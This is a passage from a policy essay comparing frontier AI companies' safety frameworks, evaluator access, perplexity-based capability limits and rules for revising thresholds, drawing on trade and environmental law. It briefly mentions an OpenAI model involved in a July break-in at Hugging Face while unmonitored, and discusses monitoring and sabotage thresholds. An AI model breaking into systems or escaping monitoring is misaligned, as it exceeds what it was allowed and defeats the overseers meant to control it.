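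A sensible default would require the developer to publish the threshold, the determination and its date, the estimate with its range, and any serious disagreement among the decision-makers. The developer could withhold technical methods and the details of dangerous tests, but would have to label and explain each omission. Under this rule, Anthropic would have stated in its August report that its central estimate was just below 2 and that it might already have exceeded 2.

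Someone other than the developer would still need to check the redactions, or the developer could label anything inconvenient as sensitive. METR recorded Anthropic's reason in November but, according to Brinsa, did not endorse it. Courts deal with a similar problem when a company claims a document contains trade secrets. A judge can read the document privately and decide how much the other side may see.

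Much of this evidence also becomes less sensitive with time. For example, there is little reason to hide a training method once rivals have found it. A developer could deposit its evidence with a third party on the day of a determination and publish it a year later, unless an independent reviewer found it still dangerous. Publication would come too late to affect the determination, but a developer that knew others would eventually read its reasoning would have to be more careful.

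Deposited records would help outsiders check other commitments. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. If Anthropic had deposited its schedule beforehand, an evaluator could confirm the delay without revealing anything about the model.

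### Evaluators with inside access

METR's November work is good evidence that evaluators with confidential access can find things other outsiders can't. Nobody who read only the public risk report could have calculated the 1.97 figure or known that Anthropic thought it might already have exceeded a factor of 2.

But the public can't check METR's judgement in the same way. METR acknowledged that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Another team with the same data might have concluded that the acceleration was 1.5 or 2.5, and readers would have had no way to decide between the estimates. Giving a second evaluator the same access would help, especially if the two evaluators reached their conclusions separately.

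METR also depends on developers for access. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, so there is little sign that this dependence has softened its reviews. But a developer that disliked a review could invite a more lenient evaluator next time.

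A regulator or legislature with the power to demand evidence could review it without being invited. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to read METR's full report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted after the August report that the Trust had not done so.

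McCandlish says METR's assessment is separate from Amodei's plan for evaluators who work inside AI companies, but he also cites it as an example of why evaluators are useful. Permanent evaluators could follow a determination as it develops, whereas METR reported on the July models almost four months later. They might also catch a missing survey answer or a misleading summary before the company published it.

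The evaluators' right to publish would matter as much as their access. If an evaluator thinks a model has reached a threshold but may tell only the company, the company gets useful advice but everyone else remains uninformed. In November, METR was at least able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. Embedded evaluators would need the same rights, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for exercising those rights.

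Even with these rights, confidential access can replace publishing sensitive evidence, but not publishing the threshold itself. If the threshold were secret, an evaluator could confirm that a model was below it, but nobody else would know what that meant. The developer could also loosen the threshold between two reviews, and both would still find the model below it.

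## Non-discrimination and consistency between developers and models

Anyone who can read a developer's thresholds and determinations can check whether the developer judged two models in the same way. Two of the European Commission's criteria, non-discrimination and consistency, cover such comparisons. Non-discrimination applies to the cases a decision-maker faces now. An agency that requires misuse filters on one company's model but not on another's equally dangerous model needs objective grounds for the difference. Consistency means that a new measure should be comparable in nature and scope to older ones in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete. If an agency already made sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, it would have a precedent for requiring identity checks on users of a model that helps people use the DNA.

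The complete-data condition limits which past decisions count as precedents. For example, a developer might refuse to strengthen its filters because its earlier models had weaker ones, even though it chose those when it knew little about the danger. Without the condition, the developer could use consistency to justify keeping the weaker filters indefinitely, even if choosing them was a mistake.

### Article 5.5 and Australia's salmon

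International trade law has a well-tested rule of this kind. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers trade restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. Under Article 5.5, a country may choose its own level of protection, but must avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" between the levels it chooses in different situations, if these result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. In 1998 the organisation's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, divided the rule into three parts. A complaining country must prove all of them:

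- The other country has set levels of protection in several different situations.
- Those levels differ in arbitrary or unjustifiable ways.
- The differences result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

*Australia – Salmon*, decided later that year, illustrates the test. Canada challenged Australia's ban on uncooked salmon imports, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. But Australia admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait. Bait goes straight into the water, and aquarium fish can end up there too. The Appellate Body accepted that these imports were at least as risky as Canadian salmon imported for eating, so Australia had no justification for treating salmon more strictly.

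For the last part of the test, the judges looked for signs that disease wasn't the real concern. Australia hadn't based the ban on a proper risk assessment. A draft report in 1995 had favoured admitting salmon under certain conditions, but the final report a year later recommended keeping the ban and didn't adequately explain the change. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving salmon within the country. The Appellate Body concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

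An unjustified difference doesn't always breach Article 5.5. Earlier in 1998, the Appellate Body had found that the European Union couldn't justify banning growth hormones in cattle while allowing carbadox, a drug that also promotes growth, in piglet feed. But it found no breach because it saw no discrimination or disguised restriction on trade.

The rule does fairly well on the three questions. It prevents a country from combining a strict level with a lax one for no good reason, other governments can compare the published import rules, and a country that loses and doesn't comply can face trade retaliation. But the rule doesn't determine how strict the level should be. Australia could have complied by admitting salmon or by banning bait and ornamental fish, and it eventually relaxed the salmon rules and tightened the others. Similarly, a developer could be consistent by putting no filters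 on any of its models.

### What makes two models comparable

In *Australia – Salmon*, two imports were comparable if they could spread the same disease, even if they differed in other ways. The same approach would make two AI models comparable if they could contribute to the same harm. Two models that give a novice equal help with a pathogen would be comparable for biological risk, even if only one could write good software.

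Training computation is a poor basis for comparing models because it is only a proxy for ability. Whether outsiders can download a model's weights is more important, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's filters. A regulator that required the same filters on an open model and a closed one would be treating different cases alike. It would have objective grounds for being stricter with the open model if it did so because the model's safeguards are easy to remove, and not because it preferred companies that sell access.

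An internal model shares some risks with a public one, but not all. Criminals can't buy access to an internal model, but spies can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may be able to change the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products. A company that keeps a model in-house can therefore justify leaving out some filters meant for customers, but not security or monitoring.

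A developer's revenue doesn't affect what its model can do. Suppose two developers have trained identical models with enough computation to fall under California's SB 53. One had revenue of $490 million last year and the other $510 million. Because the cut-off is $500 million, only the second has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The models are equally dangerous, so any justification for treating the developers differently has to be based on the burden of complying.

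If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only about 1% of the revenue of either of these two companies. The exemption makes sense for the start-up but very little sense for a company just below the cut-off. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford, since a developer with no sales and $5 billion from investors would be exempt.

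Any fixed cut-off will separate some nearly identical cases. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, suggests letting regulators decide case by case within a range. The idea comes from American banking law, which lets the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to selected banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. For AI, the full rules would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and regulators would choose which projects to include between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. Regulators could then cover a dangerous model that used less compute, but they would have more discretion and would need criteria to avoid discriminating when they use it.

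It would be better to use revenue only to decide how much paperwork a developer must complete. A company with $490 million in revenue could publish a shorter report, but its model would need the same misuse filters as a larger company's. Anthropic similarly wants to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden" when third parties decide who must provide a risk analysis. But filters that stop a novice from making a weapon are necessary even when the company running them is small.

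### One model under three frameworks

Now suppose that a single model greatly helps novices plan a biological attack and produce a known agent, but doesn't help them release it. Suppose also that a rival's downloadable model already gives the same help. Three companies' frameworks would probably give different results:

| Framework | Relevant wording | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model can "significantly help" novices create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Unclear, because the model helps with production but not deployment |
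| OpenAI, 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High |
| Meta, version 1.1 | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Not Critical, because it can't complete the attack and another model gives the same help |

Ayobami criticises Meta for applying safeguards only once a model has every ability needed for an attack. That is true of Meta's Critical level, but he also quotes its High level, which a model reaches if it gives "significant uplift" without making the whole attack possible. This model would probably reach the High level, so the difference between Meta and OpenAI is smaller than he suggests.

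None of these companies has discriminated, because each has applied its own standard. Similarly, under Article 5.5, Canada can complain that Australia is stricter about salmon than about bait, but not that Australia is stricter than Norway. Non-discrimination can therefore require OpenAI to treat another model with equally ambiguous test results as it treated GPT-5, but it can't require Meta to apply OpenAI's standard. Someone would have to set a common standard for both companies.

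Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks tested their finances against economic shocks they had invented themselves. Ayobami explains that the Federal Reserve then gave every bank the same scenarios, although banks could still use their own models to calculate the losses. He proposes that AI regulators similarly define each risk level by listing tasks, such as automating the work of an entry-level researcher. A model would reach the level if it could do any listed task or one of equal complexity or consequence for safety. The list would narrow the disagreement, but people could still argue about which unlisted tasks are equal to the listed ones.

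### Clauses that depend on rivals' safeguards

Some companies reserve the right to consider what their rivals do when setting their own standards. In a footnote to version 2.1 of its policy, in force from 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or came close to it, without adequate safeguards. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and urge the US government to regulate.

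According to Anthropic (2026), the next version changed only a footnote about security, so the clause probably lasted until the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The current version describes the old policy as requiring safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did, which overlooks the footnote.

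OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. OpenAI says that if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support that claim. The clause still appears to be in force while OpenAI rewrites the framework.

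The argument for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unfiltered model from company A leads to 30 expected deaths a year. Attackers who can use A's model gain little from a second one, so if company B removes the filters from an equally capable model, the total rises only to 31. B's filters might cost $50 million a year and prevent one expected death. If B keeps them, it may also lose customers to A, and with them revenue that funds its safety research.

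But A can now use the same argument. If A restores its filters while B's are off, attackers move to B, and annual deaths fall only from 31 to 30. Each company can truthfully report that it adds one death a year, although together they cause 31. Almost all the benefit depends on both companies having filters, which neither can ensure alone.

Under such clauses, the least careful company can set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the other company's only partly prevents this. If a rival's filters blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own blocking rate fall from 90% to 30% and still meet the condition. It would have to show that the change added little risk, but it would make that judgement itself. Ayobami thinks competing companies should never be free to abandon important safeguards and that governments should regulate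 the problem instead.

The marginal-risk argument also depends on the two models being comparable. The rival's model might be harder to use or less reliable, or its developer might add filters later. An open model can't be recalled, so its effect on risk lasts longer. A developer that wants to save money has an incentive to conclude that a worse model is just as dangerous as its own.

### What Anthropic now promises

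Anthropic's current policy drops the old clause but still makes its strongest recommended safeguards depend on what other companies do. As GovAI reports, Anthropic argues that some of its old commitments only make sense if other companies match them, but it isn't lowering its existing safeguards. The appendix on competitors describes three scenarios:

- Anthropic is ahead: it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
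- All competitors are careful: there is strong evidence that everyone who has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- One competitor has a better safeguard: Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It will make a "significant effort" to match the result but won't necessarily delay.

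None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. A single company that hides its safety work could also prevent the second commitment from applying, because Anthropic would not have strong evidence about every competitor.

The events of November 2026 show that the first commitment may require little. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic said that month it had met. But for the commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it had no close competitor. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google employee had mentioned early signs of recursive self-improvement in September. Anthropic could therefore hardly rule out a close competitor. It postponed training its next model anyway, which suggests that it can be more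 cautious than its written commitments require.

The policy does give other developers an incentive to improve, since Anthropic promises to follow a better safeguard. Amodei believes competition for recruits can also raise standards. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become interested in the practice. He has an interest in this being true, and it would work only for practices that recruits know and care about, so it is unlikely to work for a filter threshold buried in a long document.

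### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI wants a common standard so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out the proposal on 30 November 2026. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It concedes that applying any shared standard will require some judgement.

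The proposed measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it in an essay that Anews dates to 22 November. Developers usually report log-perplexity, which is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

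OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

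A limit based on perplexity is a precaution against abilities that nobody can yet describe. A limit based on known abilities would miss a new one until someone thought to test for it, while perplexity might give some warning. But a score of 0.70 doesn't show what harm a model could do, so it is hard to judge whether the safeguards required at that score would be proportionate.

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity. It doesn't measure performance on any task people care about. Developers use different data and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60,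 but only about 17% if it were 0.30.

The weakness about later training is probably the most serious for non-discrimination. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable. A threshold based only on perplexity would treat the two as comparable, and a developer could stay below it by putting more effort into later training. Telling such models apart would therefore depend heavily on the other evaluations OpenAI mentions.

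Comparing developers is difficult partly because their models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose lower scores are better, and one model scores 0.80 per token with tokens averaging four bytes, while another scores 0.90 with tokens averaging five. Their scores per byte are 0.20 and 0.18, so the second model is better even though its score per token is worse. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that developers may need to report scores per byte. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it divided text the same way and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. thezvi reports that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

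Other developers would need a test set that no one had trained on, and probably a third party to keep it secret. Even then, a model might score well because the test resembled its training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The proposal has bigger gaps than those involving perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So far, the proposal fails the three-question test because it rules out no choice and attaches no consequence to any. It does make detection somewhat easier, because OpenAI and Microsoft have published scores that others can track over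 time.

### Whether common rules favour incumbents

A common standard would stop developers from using their rivals' carelessness as an excuse, but established companies might use it to keep new ones out. Brivael Le Pogam raised this fear when he criticized Amodei's plan, and Freedom Bunker reports his point that the leading companies can afford large legal teams. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $30 million.

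The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would also leave existing liability law in place, so an established company couldn't escape a lawsuit over careless harm just by showing that it had followed the rules. The exemption answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for a challenger that has just caught up with the leaders, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying for the tests itself or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

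A limit on capability could help challengers. If every developer had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until monitoring improved, the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while others caught up. But the limit would hurt challengers if OpenAI reached 0.68, a more capable level, before the rules took effect and could keep using that model while everyone else had to stop at 0.70. To treat the companies alike, the rule would have to require OpenAI to meet the same safeguards or stop using the model.

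## Mandatory review and the rules for revising thresholds

A shared limit on capability would soon need changing. OpenAI's proposal allows the limits to move as safeguards improve, and a threshold that made sense in 2026 could be badly placed by 2028. A duty to review thresholds forces someone to look at them again, even if the people responsible would rather leave them alone. Such a duty has five parts:

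- Trigger: the date or event that starts the review.
- Reviewer: the person or body that carries it out.
- Evidence: what the reviewer must consider.
- Powers: what the reviewer may change, and in which direction.
- Default: what happens if nobody carries out the review.

A gap in one part of a review rule can make the other parts worthless. If a developer promises to review its biological threshold every year but doesn't say who will do the review or what they must read, the employee who wrote the threshold could keep the promise just by rereading it. And if there is no consequence for skipping a year, the old threshold stays in force, which benefits a developer whose threshold has become too lenient.

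### Dates, events and expiry clauses

A fixed date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, but the right interval depends on how fast models improve. METR tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time.

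If task length doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews (2³) and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones (2^0.75). It would grow more than 32,000-fold between reviews five years apart if the trend lasted that long.

The calculation only indicates how much the models may have changed since anyone last reviewed the threshold, not how much risk has changed. A model that can work on software for eight times as long isn't eight times as likely to help someone make a weapon. It might add no risk, or it might get past the one obstacle that had stopped attackers.

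Reviews also take time. METR published its November review of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it covered, and at the same rate task length would have grown about 1.9-fold over that period. Anthropic had a similar problem with a laboratory trial of biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

More frequent reviews aren't always better, because they can become rushed. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this, said the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval between tests to six months. The delay did little harm, but Anthropic itself chose the longer interval after missing its own deadline.

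Event triggers start a review after an event such as a serious accident or a determination like Anthropic's in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold. They respond to developments faster than scheduled reviews, but someone has to notice the event and admit that it counts. In March 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. That was a sensible time for a review, but the company controlled when it came. The promise no longer appears in Anthropic's policy.

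A trigger can also depend on the rate of progress. From October 2024, Anthropic had to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of improvements made since the main training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would normally come first. If it grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes only 3.8 months. Anthropic used this rule to decide when to test models, but a developer could also use it to decide when to review thresholds.

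An expiry clause ends a measure unless someone renews it, so its effect depends on which measure it covers. If misuse filters lapse after a year without a review, a developer that dislikes them can wait for them to end. If a finding that a model is below a threshold lapses after six months, the developer must either show again that the model is safe without filters or add them. The second rule gives the developer, which can prevent delay, a reason to do so.

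Regulators tend to soften expiry clauses. European pesticide approvals expire, but officials can extend them if the assessment is late through no fault of the manufacturer, as they did for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2022. The extension is fair to the manufacturer, but it keeps the product on the market when the regulator is slow. A better arrangement for AI models would combine a review every four to six months, an earlier review after an accident or a jump in test scores, and clearances that lapse if neither review takes place.

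### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

The trade agreement that Canada used against Australia's salmon ban also has a rule for measures that a country adopts before the science is settled. Under Article 5.7, a country may restrict imports provisionally if it meets four conditions:

- The scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment.
- The measure is based on the pertinent information available.
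- The country seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body applied the last two conditions to Japan in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan made exporters prove separately for each variety of a fruit that fumigation killed the moth. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on the central question of whether the variety affected the treatment. It also found that Japan had taken too long to review the rule, although the duty to do so had existed for only about four years. Japan abolished the requirement at the end of that year.

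A reasonable period depends on how hard the missing information is to obtain and on the nature of the measure. The judges didn't define it in years. In this case, the information was fairly easy to get. The same standard would work well for AI models. A developer can rerun an automated test of hacking skills in days, so it would have little excuse for leaving a cyber determination unsettled for a year. It would need more time to run a laboratory trial with novices.

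Precautionary determinations resemble these provisional measures. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence, a duty like the one in Article 5.7 would have required it to look for evidence that could settle the matter. But the article covers only restrictions, so a similar duty would not apply to a developer that finds a model below a threshold on thin evidence, even though a mistake there could be much more dangerous than an unnecessary filter. A rule for AI should treat both kinds of finding as provisional.

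### The five-year review of American air quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. A committee of seven independent scientists advises the agency and can recommend changes. If the EPA's proposal differs in an important way from the committee's recommendations, the agency must explain why. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits.

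This is a much more detailed duty than any AI company has accepted, and the EPA has still missed many of its deadlines. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and revised it only in 2008, after environmental campaigners sued and a court ordered it to complete a review. The new limit was a tenth of the old one. For much of those thirty years, the limit lagged far behind the evidence on how lead harms children.

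The lawsuit was possible because the act lets any person sue the EPA for failing to do something it requires. People who breathe the air can therefore force a review, whereas in the MetLife case only the regulated company had a right to sue. But they can't dictate the result. In a 1989 case about sulphur oxides, a federal appeals court held that a judge could order the EPA to decide whether to revise its standards, but couldn't order it to revise them.

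The five-year schedule hasn't stopped politics from influencing the limits either. In 2020 the EPA kept its yearly limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and in 2024, under a different president, it lowered the limit to 9. The Trump administration dismissed the scientific committee's members in January 2025. That November the EPA asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 limit, arguing that the agency hadn't carried out the thorough review the act requires. A procedural duty can therefore be used to challenge a stricter standard as well as a lenient one.

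| Part of the review | Article 5.7 | Clean Air Act | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reasonable period | Every five years | No set date for reviewing thresholds |
| Reviewer | The country that adopted the measure | The EPA, advised by independent scientists | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them |
| Evidence | Whatever a more objective risk assessment needs | The latest science on health effects, but not cost | Not specified |
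| Powers | Keep, change or end the measure | Raise, lower or keep the limit | Change any part of the policy |
| Default | Another country can bring a dispute | Anyone can sue to force a decision | None |

Anthropic re-examines its policy often, but the table shows that nothing in the policy requires this and that Anthropic can choose when to do it.

### How close models were when companies changed the rules

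The timing of a revision matters because a developer might change a threshold to avoid a safeguard it would soon have to apply. Five sets of changes in 2025 and 2026 were made close in time to a release or a difficult determination.

OpenAI replaced its original Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, and kept only the High and Critical levels. It also added its clause about rivals' safeguards. OpenAI said it wanted a sharper focus on severe risks and clearer requirements for safeguards, and that its usage rules and other policies could deal with persuasion. In February it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. The day after the change, it released its o3 and o4-mini models, which it had found to be below High.

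A month later, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for ASL-3, the safeguards it planned for models that could help novices make weapons. The earlier text had not required protection against insiders working for the most capable states. The version of 14 May extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

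Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which gets around the filters on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The comparison is reasonable, but an employee who stole the model and put it online would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered copy. The change made ASL-3 easier to satisfy, but it didn't affect whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, because it altered a safeguard and not the capability threshold.

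Anthropic made its largest change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it had also written that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that required a much greater effect on AI progress, though another new threshold, for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, covered much of the same danger. It also dropped the general commitment to pause.

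The new research threshold needed rewording twice within five months. Version 3.0 had described it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the pace of progress and wrote on its website that the change didn't significantly alter the substance. The policy's changelog, however, describes "some substantive changes" that better reflect what the company had intended. By October Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, so the company would probably have passed the threshold easily if it had been based on researcher productivity.

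On 8 July, Anthropic reworded the threshold to exclude cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing, because it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. Its August risk report covered models up to 15 July, one week after the change. METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. The new wording probably made little difference to whether they had, since METR found that progress had actually sped up.

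OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework again, eleven days after saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Constantin, OpenAI explained that the framework, written mostly in December 2023, no longer fitted the models it was building. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports this explanation. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

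OpenAI handled timing best of the five cases, because it applied an inconvenient standard while it was planning to replace it. On 1 September it found that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework. In November it rated its specialised cyber model GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Channel NewsAsia (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

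All five sets of changes include one made within about two weeks of a release, a difficult determination or the cut-off date of a risk report. This timing looks suspicious but doesn't prove that either company changed its rules to escape them. A company that releases a model every month is never more than about 15 days from a release, and difficult cases reveal flaws in a threshold that nobody noticed when models were far from reaching it. The dates also show that a rule against revising thresholds whenever a release is near would prevent nearly all revisions.

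### Version 3.0 and the charge of broken promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Semafor called the old system a binary trigger because Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it was certain the AI would be safe. An executive told Time magazine that such unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

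Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, because models passed the quick biological tests but the tests couldn't establish that the danger was high. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

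Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the rewrite, defended it in a personal post. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, partly to create a "forcing function", meaning a rule that makes a company build safeguards urgently because it can't proceed without them. He now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Anthropic publishes these goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and promises to grade its own progress.

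The critics' main complaint is that other people had relied on the old promise. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This participant exempted Karnofsky, whose own comments had seemed consistent. Another disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

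Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and reserved the right to change it. It also announced the change, and nobody has shown that it released a model in breach of the old text. It revoked the promise rather than violating it, and thezvi gives the company credit because revoking a commitment openly is more honest than ignoring it or quietly changing it just before a release. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

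I think the critics are right about what Anthropic gave up. It kept the safeguards for the lower biological threshold, which it already knew how to build, but dropped its general promise to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards for higher thresholds. Such a promise is most valuable when the safeguards are out of reach. The old policy made an exception if a rival was ahead and careless, but under the new one, as thezvi notes, Anthropic may cross a dangerous threshold first.

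The forcing-function argument also favours hard commitments more than Karnofsky's conclusion suggests. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters to comply with ASL-3, which was a requirement it had to meet. A goal that the company can miss without delaying a release puts less pressure on it. But a hard commitment that nobody can satisfy puts pressure on model assessors to find that the threshold hasn't been reached. It is better for a company to admit that it will go ahead anyway than to persuade itself that a dangerous model is harmless.

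GovAI takes a similar view. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In a second essay on version 3.0, thezvi concludes that the policy now rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Anthropic alone would make that decision.

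### Making it harder to loosen a threshold than to tighten it

A rule for revisions could let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but loosen one only after publishing evidence that the old threshold was wrong, waiting 60 days, and getting the consent of someone outside the company's management. Models that had already begun their final tests would stay under the old threshold.

Existing rules mostly lack this asymmetry. California's SB 53 requires a justification for any material change, whether stricter or more lenient, and under *FCC v. Fox* an American agency ordinarily needn't show that its new policy is better than the old one. But the Clean Air Act has a similar asymmetry. If the EPA relaxes a health-based air quality standard, areas that had not yet met the old one must keep controls at least as strict as before. Anthropic applies a weak version to its safety goals, saying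 it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

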